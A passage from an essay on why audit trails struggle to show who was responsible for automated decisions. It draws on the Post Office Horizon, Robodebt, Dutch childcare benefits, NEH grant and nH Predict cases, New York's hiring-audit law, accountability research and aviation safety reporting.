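Zhao's lemma also explains why an audit trail cannot show what a person understood. A caseworker who opened the payslips but misread the dates would leave the same log as one who read them correctly but was afraid to overturn the model's output. But the lemma applies only to the records the rule uses, so other evidence may distinguish the two caseworkers, such as a message to a colleague or answers given to a tribunal.

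Intent is also hard to establish from an audit trail. Whoever confirmed the email to the press address may have wanted to leak the document, or may have clicked without noticing the recipient. The trail establishes only that the chat window logged a confirmation under somebody's account. In the Pintarich case, where an Australian tax officer sent a letter he had not read, the court learned what he had intended from his earlier note and his testimony.

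Liability depends on rules that are not in the log. Zhao's verdicts concern only whether actions met a stated policy. If every caseworker had opened the payslips, the agency would have met its policy but might still have refused the woman unlawfully. If a caseworker skipped the payslips on a false claim, the agency broke its policy but may owe the claimant nothing.

When the verdict is undecidable, someone still has to decide the claimant's benefit. If the log of opened files is missing and the claimant must prove that nobody checked her payslips, she loses because of a record she never controlled. If the burden of proof is on the agency instead, it loses because it failed to keep the log. Zhao leaves open who should have that burden, and the audit trail can't settle the question.

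## What have the records shown when institutions were investigated?

Few investigators receive an audit trail as orderly as the housing agency's. In five cases from Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, courts and inquiries had to rely on whatever records the institution had kept, and often had to force it to hand them over. Two of the cases did not involve AI, but they are useful because investigators have had many years to work on them. The British Post Office's Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed formula. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning risk model, though human casework caused much of the harm. American officials reportedly used ChatGPT to review humanities grants, and patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, which they describe as an AI program.

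### The branch accounts that convicted innocent people

From 1999, Post Office branches recorded their sales and cash in Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and ran. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, who were contractors. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. If the cash fell short, the Post Office demanded the difference. The branch could not start a new period until the subpostmaster accepted the figure, so some who could not pay declared cash they did not have, and the Post Office prosecuted them for false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

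One fault, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, shows how the log could mislead. In 2015 the screen seemed to freeze while a subpostmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, each under her user account. Its records then showed £32,000 when only £8,000 had arrived, a shortfall of £24,000.

Subpostmasters also suspected that other people could change their accounts, which the Post Office denied for years. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 of them, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit and delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone at the branch had made it. For some years, the logs of this remote access recorded when support staff logged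 on and off but not what they did in between. The records could therefore establish that a branch's figures did not match its cash, but not who or what had caused the mismatch, although the Post Office treated them as evidence of the cause too.

Fujitsu held most of what a subpostmaster needed to challenge the figures. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* lists knowledge of defects, support access and audit evidence as under the supplier's practical control, while the Post Office was responsible for the prosecutions. When the 555 claimants asked for Fujitsu's log of known errors, the Post Office at first resisted, arguing that the log was irrelevant and not its to disclose. The log and the engineers' fault reports later became central to the judgment.

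Other papers showed what people had known. In autumn 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met about a fault that had left roughly 40 branches with incorrect balances. They considered having Fujitsu write an entry directly into the branch accounts. Their notes recorded that this could raise questions about "tampering", and that news of the fault might affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, blamed Horizon for her losses. Her lawyers had not seen the notes when a jury convicted her that same autumn and a judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

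In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known of bugs in Horizon but left them out of his evidence. Clarke also warned the Post Office after hearing of an instruction to shred the minutes of weekly calls about Horizon's problems. Lawyers for convicted subpostmasters learned of the advice only in 2020, during their appeals. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew.

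The question of individual blame is still open. The government set up the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in September 2020 and made it statutory in June 2021, according to the inquiry's timeline (2025). This let its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, compel people to testify and produce documents. The inquiry has since held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and reviewed more than 270,000 documents, according to the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The first volume of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. In a passage quoted in TechMarketView's *Post Office and Fujitsu knew about Horizon’s “bugs, errors and defects”* (2025), Williams promised that later volumes would demonstrate "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals connected with the Post Office and Fujitsu. In July 2026 the inquiry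 still listed only the first volume. The government had by then paid about £1.6 billion in redress.

### Why courts believed the computer

A rule of evidence helped prosecutors convict people using Horizon's figures. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its output. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it burdensome, and the older presumption took its place.

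The defence can rebut the presumption, and the legal scholar Stephen Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold for doing so is low in principle. If the defence succeeds, the prosecution must prove that the source was reliable. But a subpostmaster still needed some evidence of a fault, and the best evidence was in Fujitsu's error log. The Post Office could also point out that thousands of other branches used Horizon without complaint. Many subpostmasters later said that the Post Office had told them they were the only ones having trouble.

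The government reopened the matter in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) whether the presumption is still fit for purpose. The Ministry cautioned that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device works could slow cases, including rape cases that depend on digital evidence. It suggested distinguishing text messages and social media posts from evidence that software has itself generated. That distinction seems sensible, because a text message is usually evidence of what a person wrote, whereas the Horizon software itself calculated the shortfall.

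In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in the House of Lords to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) gives its purpose as requiring prosecutors to offer "a reasonable demonstration" that the relevant hardware and software were reliable. Its usefulness would depend on what courts accept as a demonstration. Under the old section 69, the House of Lords ruled in 1993 that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for them. A Fujitsu engineer could have vouched for Horizon just as easily, and one did so in several prosecutions. A duty to hand over the list of known faults and the remote access records would have helped Misra more than another witness saying that the system worked.

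### How Australia reconstructed Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The department's software took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The annual total is A$26,000, so the average is A$1,000 a fortnight, and the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Unless the student could disprove this, often with payslips from years before, the department raised a debt. The department unlawfully raised such debts against more than 400,000 people.

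The software worked as its designers intended, so its logs were of little help in finding out who was at fault. An investigator could use them to recalculate any debt, but the important question was why anyone had thought the calculation lawful. A Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, answered much of this in its July 2023 report by arranging emails, briefings, drafts and legal advice by date.

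In late 2014, staff at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law and that the proposal would need new legislation. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in February 2015 mentioned the need for legislation. The version that went to Cabinet soon afterwards stated that no new law was necessary and no longer explained that the scheme would rely on averaging. Each document might have looked like a routine draft, but comparing them showed that the warning was missing from the Cabinet version.

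Some of the most important documents were unfinished. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in draft advice that averaging could not be used in this way, and nobody had the firm finalise it. The consultancy PwC worked on a review of the scheme but never delivered a final report. Unfinished documents are easier to overlook or disown, and an investigator searching only for approved papers would have missed both of these. The Royal Commission recommended that the public service set standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, which suggests that it had to infer a lot.

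People outside the government had known of the legal problem for years. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that an average was not enough to establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal would have produced a published ruling, but the department did not appeal. Claimants who won escaped their debts, but the scheme continued for everyone else until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

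Establishing individual responsibility took longer still. In a sealed section of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC at first declined to investigate, reasoning that the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct and that the NACC could not impose sanctions (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how it had handled a conflict of interest. The new investigation drew on the Royal Commission's evidence, documents obtained under legal notices and more than 40 witnesses (National Anti-Corruption Commission, *Monthly update March 2026*, 2026). It concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not.

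Both findings concern what officials told other officials. *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by independent MP Kate Chaney, summarises them. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers who were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that the commission ruled out referring either official for criminal charges.

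The two inquiries judged Morrison differently. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why legislation was no longer needed. Morrison rejected this finding. *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* (SBS News) reports that the anti-corruption commission cleared him and attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because a minister can neglect to ask a question without being corrupt. But although the two inquiries had largely the same documents, investigators still had to decide, eleven years after the briefing, what a minister should have noticed in it.

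### The Dutch files with missing pages

An algorithm played only a part in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which is often described as an algorithmic scandal. From 2013 the tax office used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being incorrect, and staff examined the riskiest. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who received high-scoring applications got no explanation of the scores. But the families whose treatment first exposed the affair came under suspicion through a fraud team's investigation of a childminding agency in Eindhoven, rather than through the model. In 2014 the team stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used the agency, without first examining each family's case.

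In either case, under the tax office's interpretation of the law, a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

Parents who appealed faced a problem similar to the housing claimant's. Dutch law requires a public body to send the court every document relevant to an appeal, but the tax office had left documents out of some files, and judges had no easy way of knowing when a file was incomplete. When parents obtained their own files in 2019, many found page after page blacked out.

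In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. The memo could have settled many questions much earlier, but her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in October 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee that had questioned ministers and officials under oath concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. It blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

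The data protection authority separately examined the model's use of nationality. It found in July 2020 that the tax office had unlawfully kept and used nationality data, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the office, €2.75 million. It made no finding about the individual who chose the indicator. Dutch prosecutors declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the office or its officials. The affair led the government to resign and cost the state billions in compensation, but nobody has been publicly identified as responsible for the choice to include nationality in the model.

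### The spreadsheets behind 1,400 cancelled grants

In the first three days of April 2025, at least 1,400 people and organisations received identical emails cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York wrote in its *NEH Order* (2025) that the emails were "purportedly signed" by Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, but went out at the behest of representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office that was cutting federal spending.

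Three scholarly associations sued, and their lawyers obtained the working papers. The American Council of Learned Societies' *ACLS-AHA-MLA Lawsuit Discovery Materials* lists a spreadsheet of grants "to cancel" and "to keep", another of cancellations with an action date of 1 April, a text message from McDonald and the termination notices. The council, one of the three plaintiffs, also posted video of McDonald's sworn testimony from January 2026. One disclosed spreadsheet lists each grant's "DEI involvement" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as high, medium, low or not applicable, and another contains DOGE's own review for DEI. An outsider can compare the two assessments of a grant and then see whether it was on the list to cancel.

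According to the plaintiffs, DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related to DEI. The disclosed papers show the limits of what ChatGPT decided, because a "yes" could cancel a grant only if somebody had already decided that any connection with DEI was grounds for cancellation. That decision resembles the housing agency's cut-off of 70. A log of ChatGPT's replies would contain thousands of judgements about individual grants but would not record the decision to cancel any grant connected with DEI. Because the replies were based on short descriptions, someone who read the full application might have answered differently.

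In spring 2026 the judge ruled the mass termination "unlawful, unconstitutional, ultra vires, and without legal effect", as quoted in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*. (*Ultra vires* means beyond an official's legal powers.) The association, another plaintiff, says the disclosed records detail the role of DOGE staff and reveal breaches of federal record-keeping law. If officials did fail to keep records, the surviving ones may not fully show who instructed whom.

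This was by far the fastest of the five cases and took about a year from the emails to the ruling. The plaintiffs could obtain evidence from a few weeks of recent activity by a few people, most of whom had written things down. They still had to ask the judge to keep disclosure going when the federal government shut down in October 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The case is not over, as the plaintiffs were appealing over the closure of NEH offices and programmes, with argument set for 29 May 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding*.

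### What UnitedHealth must disclose about nH Predict

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, a form of private insurance for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to refuse care in nursing facilities against doctors' judgement. The patients' plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The lawsuit therefore depends on whether people made the decisions, as does the case about Cigna's 1.2-second reviews.

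UnitedHealth proposed to disclose only the named patients' records at first, and to have the court rule on their claims before it disclosed anything wider, but the court refused. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which documents in seven categories the company had to hand over.

| Subject | Must disclose | Need not disclose |
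|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on its design, aims, approval and use; names of the people who developed it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Oversight | Papers of the AI Review Board on nH Predict; names of its members | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Staff | Performance reviews, pay and discipline of those recommending care after hospital | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
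| Decisions | Names of medical directors and care coordinators behind notices to 300 patients | Names of everyone involved, which the company put in the thousands |
| Money | Savings expected from buying naviHealth for this kind of care | The companies' overall value and profits |

The judge also set the starting date at 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, because the plaintiffs need to know what changed. She cited a US Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it adopted naviHealth and the tool. The increase is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the tool determined any denials, since managers could have tightened the criteria at the same time. Training materials and staff targets from before and after 2019 should help separate the two explanations. If managers began to mark staff down for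 departing from nH Predict's estimates, a doctor's signature on a denial would be much weaker evidence that the doctor decided freely.

Almost everything in the middle column is a record about the system rather than one the system produced. The judge considered the code irrelevant to a claim that the company had broken its promise about who would decide. That is reasonable for this claim, but without the rules and data the plaintiffs cannot rerun a patient's case or check whether the estimate was sound. If they had been suing over the tool's accuracy, the same order would have denied them the main evidence.

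The company had 21 days to comply, and the court later extended that deadline with the plaintiffs' agreement. In August the patients' lawyers complained in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they had asked in March for UnitedHealth's filings with the federal Medicare agency and had so far received written objections but no documents. On 1 September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Three years after the families sued, no court has ruled on whether doctors or the tool made the decisions.

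### The cases side by side

| Case | System | Most useful records | Who held them | Found responsible | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Ordinary software | Error logs, meeting notes, a barrister's advice | Fujitsu, Post Office | Post Office; findings on individuals awaited in July 2026 | About 20 years to the High Court's findings |
| Robodebt | Ordinary software | Legal advice, emails, successive drafts | Two departments | The government; two officials for misleading others | 4 years to the test case, 11 to the corruption findings |
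| Dutch benefits | Self-learning model and human casework | A legal memo, complete case files | Tax office | The state and its institutions | 6 years from the Eindhoven case to the parliamentary report |
| Humanities grants | ChatGPT, reportedly | Spreadsheets, messages, testimony | NEH, DOGE staff | The government | About 1 year |
| nH Predict | Predictive tool | Still being disclosed | UnitedHealth | Nobody so far | 3 years since the lawsuit began |

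Horizon is the clearest example of records kept for daily operations incriminating the wrong person. Software of this kind attaches each entry to whichever account was in use. Anyone who reads the entries as evidence of fault will tend to blame the person at the counter, who leaves the most, rather than the engineer who wrote the faulty code, who leaves none. Robodebt's calculations similarly made honest claimants look as if they had hidden income. The other three cases offer less support for this pattern. The signature on the humanities emails did point away from DOGE, but McDonald, as head of the agency, was hardly an innocent party. It is too early to tell in the UnitedHealth case.

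There is stronger evidence that informal records identify decision-makers better than system logs do. Investigators learned who knew what from notes of a meeting, a draft advice, an unheeded memo and a spreadsheet with a column for cancellation. "Informal" is slightly misleading, because a barrister's advice is a formal document, but people wrote all these records for colleagues and did not expect outsiders to read them. They therefore had less reason to leave out doubts and motives. Such records are easy to lose, because organisations rarely design retention schedules around meeting notes. Clarke's warning about shredding concerned this kind of record.

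The judge in the Horizon case still needed system records to establish what the software had done, as well as the meeting notes to establish what people knew about it. Without Fujitsu's error log, the 2010 notes would have been evidence that staff were worried about a fault, but not of how the fault affected a branch. If an institution kept only emails, investigators could more easily question its managers, but would find it harder to prove its mistakes.

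### When the power to demand records was not enough

In every case, much of the important evidence emerged only when someone could compel disclosure. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine subpostmasters' complaints. They found faults and raised serious doubts about the prosecutions, but complained that the Post Office was withholding documents, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015. In 2019 a court that could order disclosure reached the conclusions that Second Sight had been unable to establish.

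But investigators with the power to demand records did not always receive them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could legally require information about Robodebt, and a senior official still misled the office. Dutch judges received incomplete files, although they were entitled to the complete ones. In both cases, the investigator depended on the institution to say what existed. The judge in the UnitedHealth case reduced that dependence by ordering the company to name its developers, board members and reviewers. The plaintiffs can then ask each person what else was written down, which may be a better check on completeness than more documents from the company's lawyers.

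Courts and inquiries also ordered disclosure late, after other people had found a reason for it. *Computer Weekly* published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, ten years before the High Court's findings. A former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, described remote access publicly before testifying about it. Dutch journalists and two members of parliament kept asking about the Eindhoven families when the official answers made no sense. None of them could order anyone to produce a document, but without them the courts and inquiries might not have known what to ask for.

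### The failures nobody investigated

These five cases are a poor sample of institutional decisions, because each became known only after something had gone badly wrong for many people. This selection affects all three patterns. If a log quickly identifies the right person, the institution may correct the mistake within a week, without an inquiry. If formal records are good enough to show who decided, nobody needs to search through emails. An institution that hands over its files when a claimant asks will never appear among the cases where a court had to compel it. The cases are good evidence that these failures can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

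There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because some failures never become visible. The 555 subpostmasters could compare their stories and share the cost of a lawsuit. They settled for £57.75 million, but about £46 million of that, or roughly £83,000 each, went on legal and funding costs. A woman who has lost a few months of housing benefit cannot spend that much to find out who set the cut-off at 70. If her appeal succeeds, as the early Robodebt appeals did, the agency may pay her and leave the cut-off unchanged.

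An outside investigator could test how well responsibility can be recovered in ordinary cases by trying to reconstruct 200 refusals drawn at random, including correct ones. The investigator would need the same powers over documents and witnesses as an inquiry, since otherwise a failure to reconstruct a decision might mean only that the agency had withheld a relevant email.

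## Does keeping more records make people more responsible?

An inquiry that struggles to find out who decided something will usually recommend better records, as the Robodebt Royal Commission did. The housing agency could respond to the woman's case by logging every document its caseworkers open. The log would help the next investigator, but caseworkers would know about it and change how they work. They might read more payslips, or they might just make sure the log looked right.

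### The case against more records

Heilbrunn (2026) argues in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility* that organisations are replacing accountability with auditability. They are getting better at reconstructing their decisions, while fewer of their people can answer for the results.

The argument draws on two philosophers. Günther Anders, writing in the 1950s about industrial technology and nuclear weapons, thought people had become able to produce more than they could understand. Heilbrunn sees the same gap in a bank that scores loan applications with AI. The data scientists know the model's design but not the reason for each prediction, the executives approved the model without fully understanding how it works, and the credit officer sees only a recommendation. Hannah Arendt, in her book on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, described people who follow procedures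 without judging what they are doing. Heilbrunn thinks organisations make up for their loss of understanding by adding procedures, and that staff then ask whether they followed the steps instead of whether the decision was right.

Heilbrunn describes responsibility as "invoked everywhere and assumed nowhere". Records can make this worse by giving each person a complete defence of a small part of the process. When a claimant challenges a decision, a housing manager who has a log can forward it and point out that every step took place. Without the log, the manager might have had to reopen the file and form a view.

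The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), about the spread of auditing through British public services. Auditors could seldom judge teaching or medical treatment directly, so they checked the systems that universities and hospitals used to control quality. Those institutions then built systems that were easy to check. An institution could therefore do well in an audit without anyone examining its teaching or treatment. Staff might produce paperwork for the auditors and carry on as before, which Power called decoupling. Or they might change their work to suit the audit, which he called colonisation. Academics, for example, might write whatever the assessors counted. Failed audits did not discredit auditing, because people usually responded by demanding more of it.

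### Not enough, or harmful?

Critics of records often combine the claim that audit trails are not enough to make people responsible with the claim that they make people less responsible. Suppose the housing agency refuses 400 claims a month, and its caseworkers open and read the payslips in 150 of them. The agency starts logging opened documents, and a month later the log shows that staff opened the payslips in all 400 cases. If they still read only 150 and just clicked on the rest, the log was not enough. If the extra clicking left them time to read only 100, the log did harm. It could also do harm if they read as many as before but a tribunal saw the perfect log and stopped asking questions.

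The entries would be identical in all these cases, so testing the second claim requires comparing similar decisions made with and without the records. Heilbrunn has no such comparison and relies on invented examples. The pattern the essay describes also has another possible explanation, which is that an institution that buys its model from a supplier and splits the work among several teams will tend to have more records and fewer people who understand a decision, even if the records do no damage. Heilbrunn concludes that organisations need both auditability and accountability, and that managers should be expected to challenge a model's recommendations, but doesn't recommend keeping fewer records.

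### What practitioners have noticed

Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for what happens when an organisation reshapes its work so that the work can be recorded. One of their examples is office attendance. Some employers log when staff swipe in, so some staff swipe in, have a coffee and go home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which means it also has to record when people leave.

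To find out how common such effects are, the researchers surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
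| The organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after it began | 22% |
| Outside organisations had queried or challenged the records | 11% |

Of the 58 who saw a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive. Some said employees had become more careful about recording orders and customer details. Better records are a benefit, but they do not necessarily mean better decisions. One respondent, however, described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A log that kept every version would have exposed this. Others said staff had become depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

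The last row of the table may matter most, because Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that asks questions. Few of these respondents knew of an outsider who had asked about the records, but most had no more than five years' experience, so they may not have heard about every query.

The survey cannot show whether record-keeping makes people more or less responsible, because it did not measure responsibility or include a comparison group. The answers are also only respondents' impressions of their colleagues. Slightly more respondents reported resistance than reported any change in behaviour, which suggests that some understood the questions differently from the researchers. The survey is still reasonable evidence that record-keeping can lead some people to take more care and others to falsify the records.

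### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tried to make employers more responsible by requiring them to publish audits. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post the results online and tell candidates about the tools.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

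For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. After the researchers checked the results, the study counted 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices were from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Employers judge for themselves whether this is the case, so two companies could use the same tool and have different duties because one says that its recruiters give the score no more weight than the CV. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, be unaware of the law, consider itself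 exempt or be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the employer complied. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' enquiries, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fell below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Not posting a bad audit makes commercial sense, because it could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The law therefore gives employers a reason to avoid testing their tools or to withhold the results. *Null Compliance* could not prove that employers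 were withholding bad audits, but its findings are what one would expect if they were.

### The same audits, read twice

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but most of the auditors' test calls to the hotline never reached the department. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls were misrouted. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

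The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, some involving the auditors' independence and methods. The records were the same, so the difference came from how the reviewers read them. The department had a workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office, though it could have.

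In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. She added that it had received few complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance if the hotline sends complaints elsewhere. After the state audit, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

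Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities.

New York's experience is strong evidence that requiring records is not enough. It is weaker evidence of harm, since nobody knows how much these tools discriminated before the law or whether they discriminate less now. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. That could help or hurt applicants, depending on how fair its human recruiters are.

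### Expecting to justify a decision

Psychologists have made the comparison that the survey and the New York studies lack, although on a smaller scale. They ask volunteers to make a judgement and tell only some of them that they will have to justify it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research to establish when expecting to justify a judgement reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) identified 266 experiments published by the end of 2016.

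Philip Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must know before they decide that they will have to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

The usual explanation is that people avoid unnecessary mental effort. If they know what the audience thinks, agreeing is easiest. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments in favour of what they did. When neither is possible, they have to imagine what a critic might say, which can lead them to notice weaknesses in their own reasoning.

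Caseworker 117 has little reason to question the model's suggestion, which is on the screen from the start, and may know that the manager sends back any decision that departs from it. If the agency required a written reason after each click, the caseworker would probably still agree with the model but explain the agreement better. A caseworker who had to record a view before seeing the score, and defend it to someone from another office, would have more reason to open the payslips.

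Experienced professionals are also tempted to please their audience. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, ran a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, but it could also lead them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. A review by Hall (2015) lists other studies linking accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

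What people have to justify also matters. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging people by how they reached a decision instead of by how it turned out, but points out blind spots in that research. In Margaret Brtek and Stephan Motowidlo's 2002 experiment on job interviews, for example, volunteers made more valid judgements when they expected to justify their method than when they expected to justify their accuracy.

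These findings seem to contradict Heilbrunn, who blames an excessive concern with procedure, but "process" can mean either a caseworker's reasoning or the steps the caseworker completed. A reviewer examines the reasoning by asking why the caseworker believed the payroll data and not the claim form, and checks a step by asking whether the caseworker opened the payslips. Software can log steps automatically, but somebody has to ask about the reasoning, so an agency that sets out to examine how its staff think may end up recording only which steps they completed.

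### Records kept for learning

Aviation has long kept some records to learn from mistakes instead of to assign blame. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

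The United States set up a national reporting scheme soon afterwards. Since 1976, pilots and others have sent reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they have less to fear from reporting to it than to the aviation regulator. The regulator agrees not to fine pilots or suspend their licences for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, and the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

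Accident investigations follow a similar principle. Under international rules, their sole purpose is to prevent accidents, and other proceedings deal with blame. In the United States, a person suing for damages cannot use the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence, but can use the facts its investigators collected. An investigation meant to prevent accidents can therefore still provide facts for deciding who is to blame.

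Fear of blame affects what people write down, as Amy Edmondson found in a 1996 study of medication errors in eight hospital units. The better-led units had more errors on record, contrary to her expectation, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. If the housing agency ranked its teams by the number of errors they reported, it might reward the team that hid the most errors.

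The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas a caseworker loses nothing when a valid claim is refused. A crash is also impossible to overlook, but an agency may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim. The claimant needs her money as well as a better system, so the agency would have to reopen her claim before removing any names from a report.

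The agency could still adopt the basic arrangement of protecting people who report their own unintentional mistakes. A caseworker who realised in May that they had misread a payslip in April could report it without risking discipline, and the agency would correct the refusal. The policy team that kept the cut-off at 70 after a warning would not be protected, because it acted deliberately.

### What to change besides the amount of recording

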